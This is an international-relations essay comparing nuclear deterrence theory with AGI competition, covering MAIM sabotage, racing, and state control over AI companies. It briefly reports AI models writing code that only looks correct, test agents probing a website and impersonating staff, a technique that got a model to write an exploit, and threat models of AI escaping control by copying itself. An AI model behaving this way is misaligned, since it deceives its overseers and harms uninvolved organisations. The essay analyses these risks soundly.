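The realists' conclusions about nuclear weapons depended on facts about those weapons, so each conclusion applies to AI only if the facts behind it do too. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how far they do. Their five essays concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, complains that policy discussions of AGI routinely begin by comparing it with the nuclear revolution. A general comparison settles very little. The nuclear arguments rested on six more specific facts:

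1. Everyone could see what the weapon did, and a large war would ruin both sides. Brodie's case for averting war started here.
2. Either somebody had exploded a nuclear weapon or nobody had. Herz's limit on first use needed this clear line.
3. Bombs required scarce materials that inspectors could look for.
4. Governments owned the weapons.
5. Some nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate, as Waltz's peace required.
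6. A bomb had no aims of its own, so controlling it meant controlling people.

### Visible and shared destruction

When Brodie wrote about the atomic bomb in 1946, it had already destroyed two cities. Morgenthau never saw a thermonuclear war, but he could reason from Hiroshima and from tests whose force physicists had measured. Nobody has yet seen the effects of superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, so every account of them is a forecast.

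The forecasts differ widely, even on timing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicted in the 2025 collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. AI has since moved quickly towards Brundage's forecast but has not yet met it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports in *Data Insights* that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. But when it tried six models on real tasks from its own office in November, none met the standard it sets for employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

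It is also unclear who would suffer from advanced AI. A superintelligence that escaped control might harm everyone, as a nuclear war would, but one that obeyed its owner might let a single state overwhelm the rest. The risk of losing control gives rival states a reason to hold back together, but each also has a reason to hurry in case another state gets there first.

Leaders therefore have to act on beliefs that no event has tested. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that stability depends more on what leaders expect of AI than on how close it really is. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, gives an example from the American bombing of Iran in 2026. He thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's contribution and almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway.

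### No moment of first use

The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, and the first nuclear power station opened in 1951. AI developed in the opposite order, with companies selling chatbots to the public before armed forces adopted the same products. According to a Financial Times report that Ferguson quotes, the US military ran Anthropic's Claude alongside Palantir's targeting system, Maven, during the war on Iran. Programmers were using Claude to write software at the same time. Governments cannot promise never to be the first to use AI, because it is already widely used.

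Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, explain why this makes arms control difficult. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns very little about the country's tanks and aircraft, but an inspector checking a government's use of AI might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its forces use them. That could reveal the country's military weaknesses and its companies' trade secrets, so governments may refuse such inspections even when both sides would gain from restraint. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control. They think leading states and companies could make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI by giving it distinctive hardware or safety rules, but nobody has done so yet.

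The United States and China have both committed to a narrower limit, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the defence analyst Iskander Rehman notes in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. This is the closest thing AI has to Herz's limit, which was attractive because outsiders could see whether a government had crossed it. They could not see whether a government had given up human control. Rehman also cites Herbert Lin of Stanford, who objects that promises to keep a human "in the loop" often leave unclear whether they cover the software that assesses an early warning. A president might base the final decision on a judgement that a machine had already made.

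There may be no clear moment when advanced AI arrives, either. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. Rehman expects no comparable evidence when the first superintelligence begins work. Measured progress has so far been gradual. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year, at a steady rate, since September 2024 on an index that combines many tests. But a steady average can hide jumps in particular skills. Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing.

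### Scarce chips and copyable software

AI's physical requirements resemble those of nuclear weapons. Training and running the best models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts of electricity, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

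Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Brundage thinks it is feasible to know where the most advanced chips are, but he doubts that outside observers could tell whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants faced the same problem with uranium plants in 1946.

Chips are also becoming much less scarce. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, although Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold. Each chip also does more useful work as software improves. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this to a $50,000 car selling for $296 two years later,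 and estimates that the price of AI is falling four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower figure of 5- to 10-fold a year.

These figures cover the cost of running a model, not of training it. Even so, such rapid price declines make any limit based on computing power hard to maintain. If a dangerous task costs $1 million to run today and the price falls 13-fold a year, it will cost about $77,000 next year, $5,900 the year after and $455 the year after that. If the price falls fivefold a year, the task will cost $8,000 after three years. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has never fallen nearly this fast.

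People can also copy software, which they can't do with plutonium. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights for anyone to download. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months on Epoch AI's measure of general ability. In hacking, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and called it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true, since a few months' progress can make a large difference. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safety restrictions, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are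 catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

Theft could shorten the gap further. Brundage cites RAND research that found the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out a sophisticated state attacker. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and it did not have a bomb until 1949. A government that stole a model could run it as soon as it had the chips. Scarce hardware therefore helps determine who develops a new capability first, but it may delay others by only months.

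Fearon worries more about this spread than about war between great powers. He writes that if AI enabled anyone to design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Nuclear materials were too scarce for individuals to build bombs, so the classical realists could concentrate on governments.

### Private ownership

The scientists of the Manhattan Project worked in isolation for a government that owned everything they made, whereas companies build today's most advanced AI. Since August 2024, companies have owned every site that has held the record for the largest AI data centre, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

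Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between the United States and China and the other among a handful of American companies. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each order their own side to stop, but an American president who wanted to slow AI would first have to restrain companies that fear losing to one another. Each company could argue that its competitors were still going ahead.

Private ownership might make AI either harder or easier for governments to watch. Rehman fears that companies could develop important military technology without Washington's knowledge, which would undermine any agreement that depends on each side knowing its own capabilities. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to advertise their breakthroughs because they want customers. Anthropic's behaviour in April 2026 fits both views, since it announced Mythos publicly but gave access only to some 50 large organisations.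 The premise that AI is privately owned could also change faster than the others, because governments have taken over private technology before, as when Lincoln seized the telegraph network during the American Civil War.

### Retaliation against a state with AGI

Fearon argues that AGI could end mutual nuclear vulnerability only by making possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he considers both very unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could also add decoys, move its forces at random or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A government worried about an enemy's missile defence could smuggle bombs into that enemy's country instead.

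Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 separate targets and has a 99 per cent chance of success against each. If the outcomes are independent, it will destroy all of them only about 13 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one target survives, and a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

But the chances might not be independent, because one cyberattack on a command system could disable many launchers at once. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons themselves. He admits he has no answer if AI could manipulate the people in the chain of command. His case is strong against better versions of known weapons but weaker against a superintelligence, because nobody can list in advance the methods it might find. Rehman is a little less confident. He suggests that AI might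 locate submarines from tiny disturbances in the water, but could also control swarms of underwater drones that imitate submarines. He expects the advantage to pass back and forth between the side that hides and the side that searches.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, extends the doubts to conventional war. Weisiger argues that even a perfect strategist would often lose to an opponent who acted unpredictably. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 looks brilliant now, but it would have failed if the Allies had noticed in time where the main attack was coming. AGI could identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Victory on the battlefield also may not bring political control, as the United States found in Iraq and Afghanistan.

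These are good reasons to doubt that the first state with AGI would easily defeat a competent rival. But most of Weisiger's examples involve opponents who could adapt to each other, like Russia and Ukraine. The examples are weaker evidence about a contest between very unequal sides, and he accepts that the Iraq War showed how badly an unprepared army can lose.

He also thought cyberwar was where AGI was most likely to outperform people. Five months later, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also combined several weaknesses in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into a way to take complete control of a machine. The consequences for ordinary people have so far been small. Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This mildly supports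 Weisiger, although such a poll would not detect an attack that a government was holding in reserve.

Ferguson compares the American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, though he calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect". He argues that because China is behind, it may act before the United States can use its advantage, most likely by taking control of the sea around Taiwan and with it the supply of advanced chips. He wants an early arms control agreement to remove China's incentive to act first.

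Ferguson's own comparison offers some reassurance, because the Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building a bomb rather than attacking. China has even less reason to panic, since it already has nuclear weapons and Anthropic itself expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans go first and then copy them. Still, Ferguson would be right if a government were frightened enough to attack, and China's leaders may not share Fearon's confidence in nuclear retaliation. Deterring rivals by threatening their AI projects, as in the MAIM proposal, raises separate problems.

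### Software that acts

A warhead does nothing until somebody launches it. The faulty alarms of the Cuban missile crisis were dangerous only because of how people might respond. Nuclear safety has therefore always depended on locks, procedures and chains of command. Developers of advanced AI must also make sure the system itself does what they intend, a challenge researchers call the alignment problem. Rehman finds no equivalent in the nuclear age.

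Current AI systems already give some evidence of the difficulty. Brundage notes that AI models sometimes write code that looks like a solution instead of solving the problem. In October 2026, during an outside company's tests of AI behaviour, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. They reached no private data. The episode shows software taking hostile-looking actions against an organisation that was not part of any conflict, though it does not prove that the agents had lasting aims of their own.

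Deterrence might not work on a much more capable AI system that escaped its makers' control. Waltz's argument assumes an opponent with cities to lose, and a program that can copy itself to other computers has none. Fearon concludes that AGI will not overturn the nuclear revolution, but his conclusion covers only what governments might do with AI. He says he has no considered view on AI that threatens security on its own, which is the possibility that most alarms many AI researchers.

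### Do theorists need to start again?

In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, a 2024 review of the field, Bode found that scholars of strategy mostly fit AI into concepts they already had, many of them from structural realism. Some treat AI as a neutral tool, and others as a force that follows its own logic and leaves governments only the choice of how to adapt. Bode also found newer work in which scholars question the idea of an AI arms race and examine which actors matter besides states. In *Tech-tonic shift* (India's World, 2026), Atul Mishra argues that AI is affecting international relations but, on current evidence, is unlikely to change them fundamentally, and Weisiger agrees about war.

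Kreps thinks AGI could weaken the security dilemma by forecasting how each rival would react to a blockade or a troop movement. The most dangerous time would then be the uncertain period before AGI arrives, so fast, open progress would be safer than slow, secret progress. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies careless. In 2023 companies sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model.

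Fearon's essay raises another problem for Kreps's proposal. Wars between great powers are rare and differ greatly from one another, so nobody could check whether an AGI's forecasts of them were accurate. A government in a crisis would also have to trust a forecast that its rival's software might have influenced. The proposal depends on openness that competition discourages, and for now Brundage has the stronger argument on this point.

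Realists can probably keep their account of anarchy and the security dilemma. Structural realism can treat AI as another source of state power, as it treats oil or steel. It is less able to explain a company that decides which governments may use a model, or software that acts against its owner, because it assumes that states are the actors that matter. Realist premises about hardware and nuclear retaliation hold best for AI, much better than those about who acts and what counts as an act.

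| Nuclear-era premise | Does it hold for AI in late 2026? | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| The destruction is plain to all | Fails: the effects of superintelligence are forecasts | Agreement that major war had become senseless |
| Both sides would suffer it | Unknown: AI might ruin everyone or favour one state | A shared interest in restraint |
| A clear line separates use from non-use | Fails, except for narrow cases such as nuclear launch decisions, where it is hard to check | Herz's limit and the nuclear taboo |
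| The materials are scarce | Holds for advanced chips and large data centres, fails for trained models | International control and non-proliferation |
| States own the weapon | Fails: companies own the leading models, though governments could take them over | Treaties between governments |
| Nuclear forces can survive and retaliate | Holds for now, unknown against superintelligence | Waltz's and Jervis's explanation of the peace |
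| The weapon has no aims of its own | Unknown: present systems sometimes act against their makers' intentions | Safety through control of people |

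## Deterrence and the balance of power between AI rivals

A government that fears a rival's AI can try to stay ahead or threaten to wreck the rival's project before it succeeds. Both policies assume that somebody might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Fearon doubts that anyone could gain one over a nuclear state. But governments will act on their own beliefs, which may differ from his.

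### The case for seeking a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called his position "AGI realism" in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He held that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that the United States must lead, and that the country must not lose control of what it builds. He argued that once AI systems can do AI research, they may fit many years of progress into one, so a lead of months could become overwhelming. If research ran ten times faster, a rival six months behind would be five years behind at the old pace. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with much newer technology destroyed a very large Iraqi army and lost few of its own soldiers.

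Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a lead allows time for safety. If two states are nearly level, neither can stop to test its systems without falling behind, but a state that is a year or two ahead can. The leading state could also offer China a share of the benefits from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund that bets on AI's growth.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits with countries that joined, until its opponents saw no point in holding out. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Amodei as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In *The Adolescence of Technology*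 (January 2026), he put more weight on caution. He still wanted to withhold chips from China, partly because the time gained would let democracies build AI more carefully, and he argued that democracies must not use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens.

A lead in AI makes anyone safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety testing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States. A government with a six-month lead and nine months of testing to do would have to cut the testing or lose the lead. President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", gives little reason to think he would choose the testing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who quote the slogan in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear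 determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could prompt China to start racing.

Seeking a lead is also less realist than Aschenbrenner's label suggests, because realists would expect other states to resist an attempt at dominance, even a well-intentioned one.

### How MAIM works

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their proposal on that resistance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage.

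Suppose a government sees that a rival is about to gain dominance through an AI project. It cannot trust the rival's promises of good behaviour, so it regards the project as a threat to its survival. It is able to damage the project and says that it will. If the rival believes this, it holds back. Both states are in the same position, so neither tries to gain dominance. Other countries, including allies, have a further reason to stop such a project because they fear it might escape its makers' control.

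A government would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and after that to missiles. Starting with milder attacks gives the rival a chance to back down. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities, and agree to inspections.

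All this requires at least four things:

1. Both governments know which activity would bring an attack.
2. Each can tell whether the other is doing it, early enough to act.
3. Each can disable the other's project and can convince the other that it would.
4. An attack on a project does not grow into a general war.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, adds two more conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the forbidden line, and the punishment must outweigh what the state hopes to gain. Very few punishments would outweigh permanent security if the alternative were subjugation.

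### Two states, six months apart

In a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear-armed states, A has better AI than B. B's intelligence service reports that A is about to hand its AI research over to AI systems, and that this will give A a decisive strategic advantage within six months. B threatens to disable A's data centres unless A stops.

B may be wrong. Suppose its analysts detect 90 per cent of real bids for dominance but also mistake ordinary work for a bid 10 per cent of the time, and that the chance of a real bid was 5 per cent before their report. The report raises that chance to only about 32 per cent, but B might sabotage the project anyway. If its leaders think domination would be as bad as nuclear war, and that sabotage would certainly work but carry a 10 per cent risk of such a war, sabotage looks better to them whenever the chance of a real bid exceeds 10 per cent. At 32 per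 cent, they could rationally sabotage a project that they believe is probably harmless.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that such errors are likely because chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, while a breakthrough may come from a new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost far less than its American competitors. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because B needs the inspections to know when its threat applies.

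A may also deny that it has crossed any line. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Current research, in which AI assists human engineers, would remain acceptable. But the human share of the work can shrink a little every month, so B would have no obvious reason to act on any particular day. Rendall and colleagues already see early signs of such a process in the crucial role of AI coding agents.

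Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid. This is true, but such an attack is a rare and plainly hostile act, whereas AI research goes on every day and most of it is harmless to B.

B must also be able to do enough damage. Suppose A needs six more months of work, and B can attack once every two months. If each attack sets A back one month, A still finishes in about a year. B can stop A indefinitely only if each attack undoes at least two months of work. Abecassis observes that developers can restart from a saved copy of a model, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably reached only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games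 he has seen, sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that, for now, the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of advanced chips for months or years, though an attack on that scale would be hard to present as anything short of war.

Even if A believes the threat, it may carry on. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If A would lose the project either way, it might as well try to finish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that A could keep its other AI work and give up only the most dangerous method. This is their best reply, because deterrence needs a reward for compliance. But the reply works only if B can tell the dangerous method from the rest, which brings back the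 problem of the blurred line.

A can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. B's leaders might then prefer risking domination to risking nuclear war. If so, B's threat was a bluff, and A may guess this.

### Preventive sabotage and nuclear retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of what makes retaliation work, such as a clear trigger and an attacker whom the victim can identify. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this is the wrong standard because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They argue that the attack comes before the danger arrives and can discourage a project even if nobody claims responsibility. They are right about this difference, but attacking first creates other problems.

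| | Retaliation after a nuclear attack | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nuclear explosions, or missiles in flight | A forecast of what a rival's research will produce |
| Cost of waiting for better evidence | Small, if the victim's forces can survive | Possibly the state's independence |
| What carrying out the threat achieves | Little or nothing for the victim | Delays or ends the danger |
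| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| Likely result of one mistake | Nuclear war | Damaged data centres and some risk of war |

The threat of sabotage is in one respect more credible than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage could still save the state that carries it out after deterrence has failed, whereas nuclear retaliation would save nobody by then, which was Kavka's paradox. But this benefit also tempts B to attack early, since B might gain by damaging A's project even if A has respected every limit. A nuclear power has no similar motive to retaliate for an attack that has not happened. Because A knows that B has this motive, A can't rely on obeying B's limits to keep its project safe.

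Arnold describes how mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could turn into a race to attack. State A expects state B to strike its AI project if B thinks the project is close to success, so A considers striking first, and B expects that too. Herz feared the same spiral between nuclear powers, and second-strike forces eased it. MAIM has no equivalent of those forces, since it depends on keeping the AI projects exposed to attack.

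Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a different precedent, American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Israel set an earlier one in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq then continued its programme in secret. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but the United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons either. These cases give B some reason to think that preventive attacks are possible, but very little reason to think that they are safe against a country like A.

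### Would faster development be safer?

Kreps prefers shortening the uncertain period before AGI to making threats. She cites the early Cold War as a precedent, since she attributes the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty about capabilities and intentions.

In her account, governments and companies would build their own forecasting systems and voluntarily share test methods, assumptions and formats. She does not expect the United Nations to run a common system. If rivals' systems forecast roughly the same consequences of a blockade, their diplomats would have a common starting point. She assumes only that outsiders can see test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, while the designs stay secret.

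Her argument works if moving faster does not itself add too much danger. At a 2 per cent annual risk of war, ten uncertain years carry a total risk of about 18 per cent, and five years carry about 10 per cent. But if hurrying raises the annual risk above 4 per cent, the five years become more dangerous than the ten. The carelessness that Brundage fears would add further risk.

Uncertainty also caused only part of the trouble in the early Cold War. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because he knew how far the Soviet Union was behind the United States. In the case of A and B, better information might calm B by showing that A is years from success, but it might also prove that B has only six months before A succeeds.

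Kreps admits that a state that discloses its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. Her case for openness is much better than her case for speed, and governments could be open without moving fast. Published test results and a count of large data centres would help B judge A's progress at any pace, especially a slow one.

### Winning without control

The nuclear realists had to ask what victory meant if the winner's cities were in ruins. An AI race raises a similar question, because the winner might not control the AI it has built. Rendall and colleagues name three risks of racing: a state may be overtaken, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Scholars of arms races know the first two well. The third undermines the purpose of racing, because the first state to reach superintelligence could turn international anarchy into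 a hierarchy with the AI, rather than the state, at the top.

The finance scholar David Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a shared danger of this kind would not restrain both sides the way mutual assured destruction did. His model is more elaborate, but simple numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that gets it first and nothing to the other, and has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both states equally.

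| Outcome for one state | If the catastrophe costs each state 100 | If it costs each state 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It gets there first | 60 | −120 |
| Its rival gets there first | −20 | −200 |
| Neither builds it | 0 | 0 |

Coming first is worth 80 points more than coming second in both columns, because the catastrophe harms the winner and loser equally. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe will not slow a race that has already begun. It only increases the number of situations in which states race despite expecting to end up worse off. He also expects that smaller disasters will not serve as warnings, because they don't change the benefit of coming first.

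The cancellation assumes that the catastrophe is equally likely whoever builds the system, and that somebody will certainly build it. If A thought B would be more careful, the size of the disaster would matter again, and A might prefer to come second. And in the right-hand column, both states would do best if neither built the system, so each has good reason to stop if it is confident that the other will too. Tan himself cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint before the race begins becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first.

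*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise allows that winning could do more harm than good, and cites Katzke and Futerman's description of the race as a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma each races only because it expects the other to. The left-hand column is close to a prisoner's dilemma and the right-hand column is a trust dilemma, so which one governments face depends largely on how dangerous they think the technology is.

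Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe systems, or having the winner share the prize. If the winner shared it equally, neither state would gain by being first. Amodei also proposes sharing benefits, but only with countries that support the coalition. No authority above states could make a dominant winner keep its promise to share.

Realists therefore need to revise what they mean by winning. Building the most advanced AI first benefits a state only if it can also control the system, and policies that improve its chance of being first may reduce its chance of control. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) proposes a useful measure, the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a state could build the most advanced system and still fall behind. This revision is smaller than the one nuclear weapons required, because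 a well-controlled superintelligence might still bring its owner great advantages, whereas nobody could expect to gain from an all-out nuclear war.

### How far to trust a threat of sabotage

The risk of nuclear war under deterrence is still uncertain after 77 years without one, and MAIM has no record at all. Mistakes under MAIM would usually do less damage, since they would ruin a data centre rather than a city, but there could be many more of them. If each open attack had a 5 per cent chance of starting a major war, ten attacks would carry a total risk of about 40 per cent.

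This form of deterrence may also become more dangerous over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), prefer it to racing because it slows both sides down. But they warn that AI may improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage stops working. A government that still wanted to stop its rival would then have to consider missile strikes, which would risk nuclear escalation.

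Some RAND analysts would rather make attacks pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should avoid an all-out race and make its AI industry resilient enough to deter an attack, an approach inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. To supporters of MAIM, however, a heavily protected project looks like a bid for dominance.

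The disagreement is over whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If Fearon is right that it is not, B can tolerate A's lead, and resilience makes both sides calmer. If Aschenbrenner is right that it is, protecting A's project protects what B fears most. Governments do not know who is right, so they should avoid steps that would be disastrous in either case. They could protect the AI that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on, since this threatens nobody, and leave the largest research sites open to inspection. Mueller notes that it would be hard to keep the American industry vulnerable on purpose anyway, because several private companies own it and it has much spare capacity.

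Relying on MAIM for long would probably be riskier than relying on nuclear deterrence was, because a government would have to act on forecasts, with little time to correct them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to limits they can verify, which is a more modest aim than the comparison with nuclear weapons implies.

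## Sovereignty and responsibility when companies and AI systems act

Accounts of the race for a lead and the threat of sabotage both treat each state as a single actor that decides what to build. But in late 2026, companies own the strongest AI systems, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Realists might therefore have to accept that companies have displaced states as the main actors, or that AI systems could become actors whose own aims matter to international politics.

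### Can a company refuse its government?

Waltz answered an earlier version of the first claim in 1979, when many scholars thought multinational companies were making states less important. He argued that states set the rules under which other organisations operate and can rewrite those rules in a crisis. Companies have occasionally had more independence than this. The English East India Company, for example, had its own army and governed much of India until the British government took over in 1858. A fair test of an AI company's independence is whether it could refuse a direct order from its government and keep operating.

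Anthropic received such an order in June 2026. On 9 June it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The company still complied at once, although it said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

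Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could do the same. It still trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and a large allocation of computing power.

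By Waltz's standard, the state won easily. Anthropic even agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, and objected only that the June order had not followed a fair and transparent legal process. The company had already tried to limit the military use of Claude, and the Defense Department had responded by trying to designate it a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order had more to do with this feud than with alarm about the model.

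Companies have more success influencing a government before it has decided. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that his former adviser David Sacks had telephoned him with concerns that some people in the industry shared. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30, according to Lawfare. Arms manufacturers have long had this kind of influence, and it lasts only while the president is willing to listen.

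### The voluntary framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the signed order published in the Federal Register, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models it covers. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help officials choose those partners. Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

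Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and makes his full case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal research organisation. He argues that no single measure amounts to licensing, but that the treatment of Anthropic was a warning to every other developer. Two weeks after the June order, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, reached the same conclusion as Conner.

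Two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that by July officials were also deciding which organisations got early access to new models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases. Conner's account fits the companies' behaviour better, but a normal licensing system has published conditions. In October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found about the framework, including a seven-page text dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Just Security argues that courts would quickly strike down a mandatory permit with no law behind it, but a lawsuit can take months, and few companies could do without their main product for that long.

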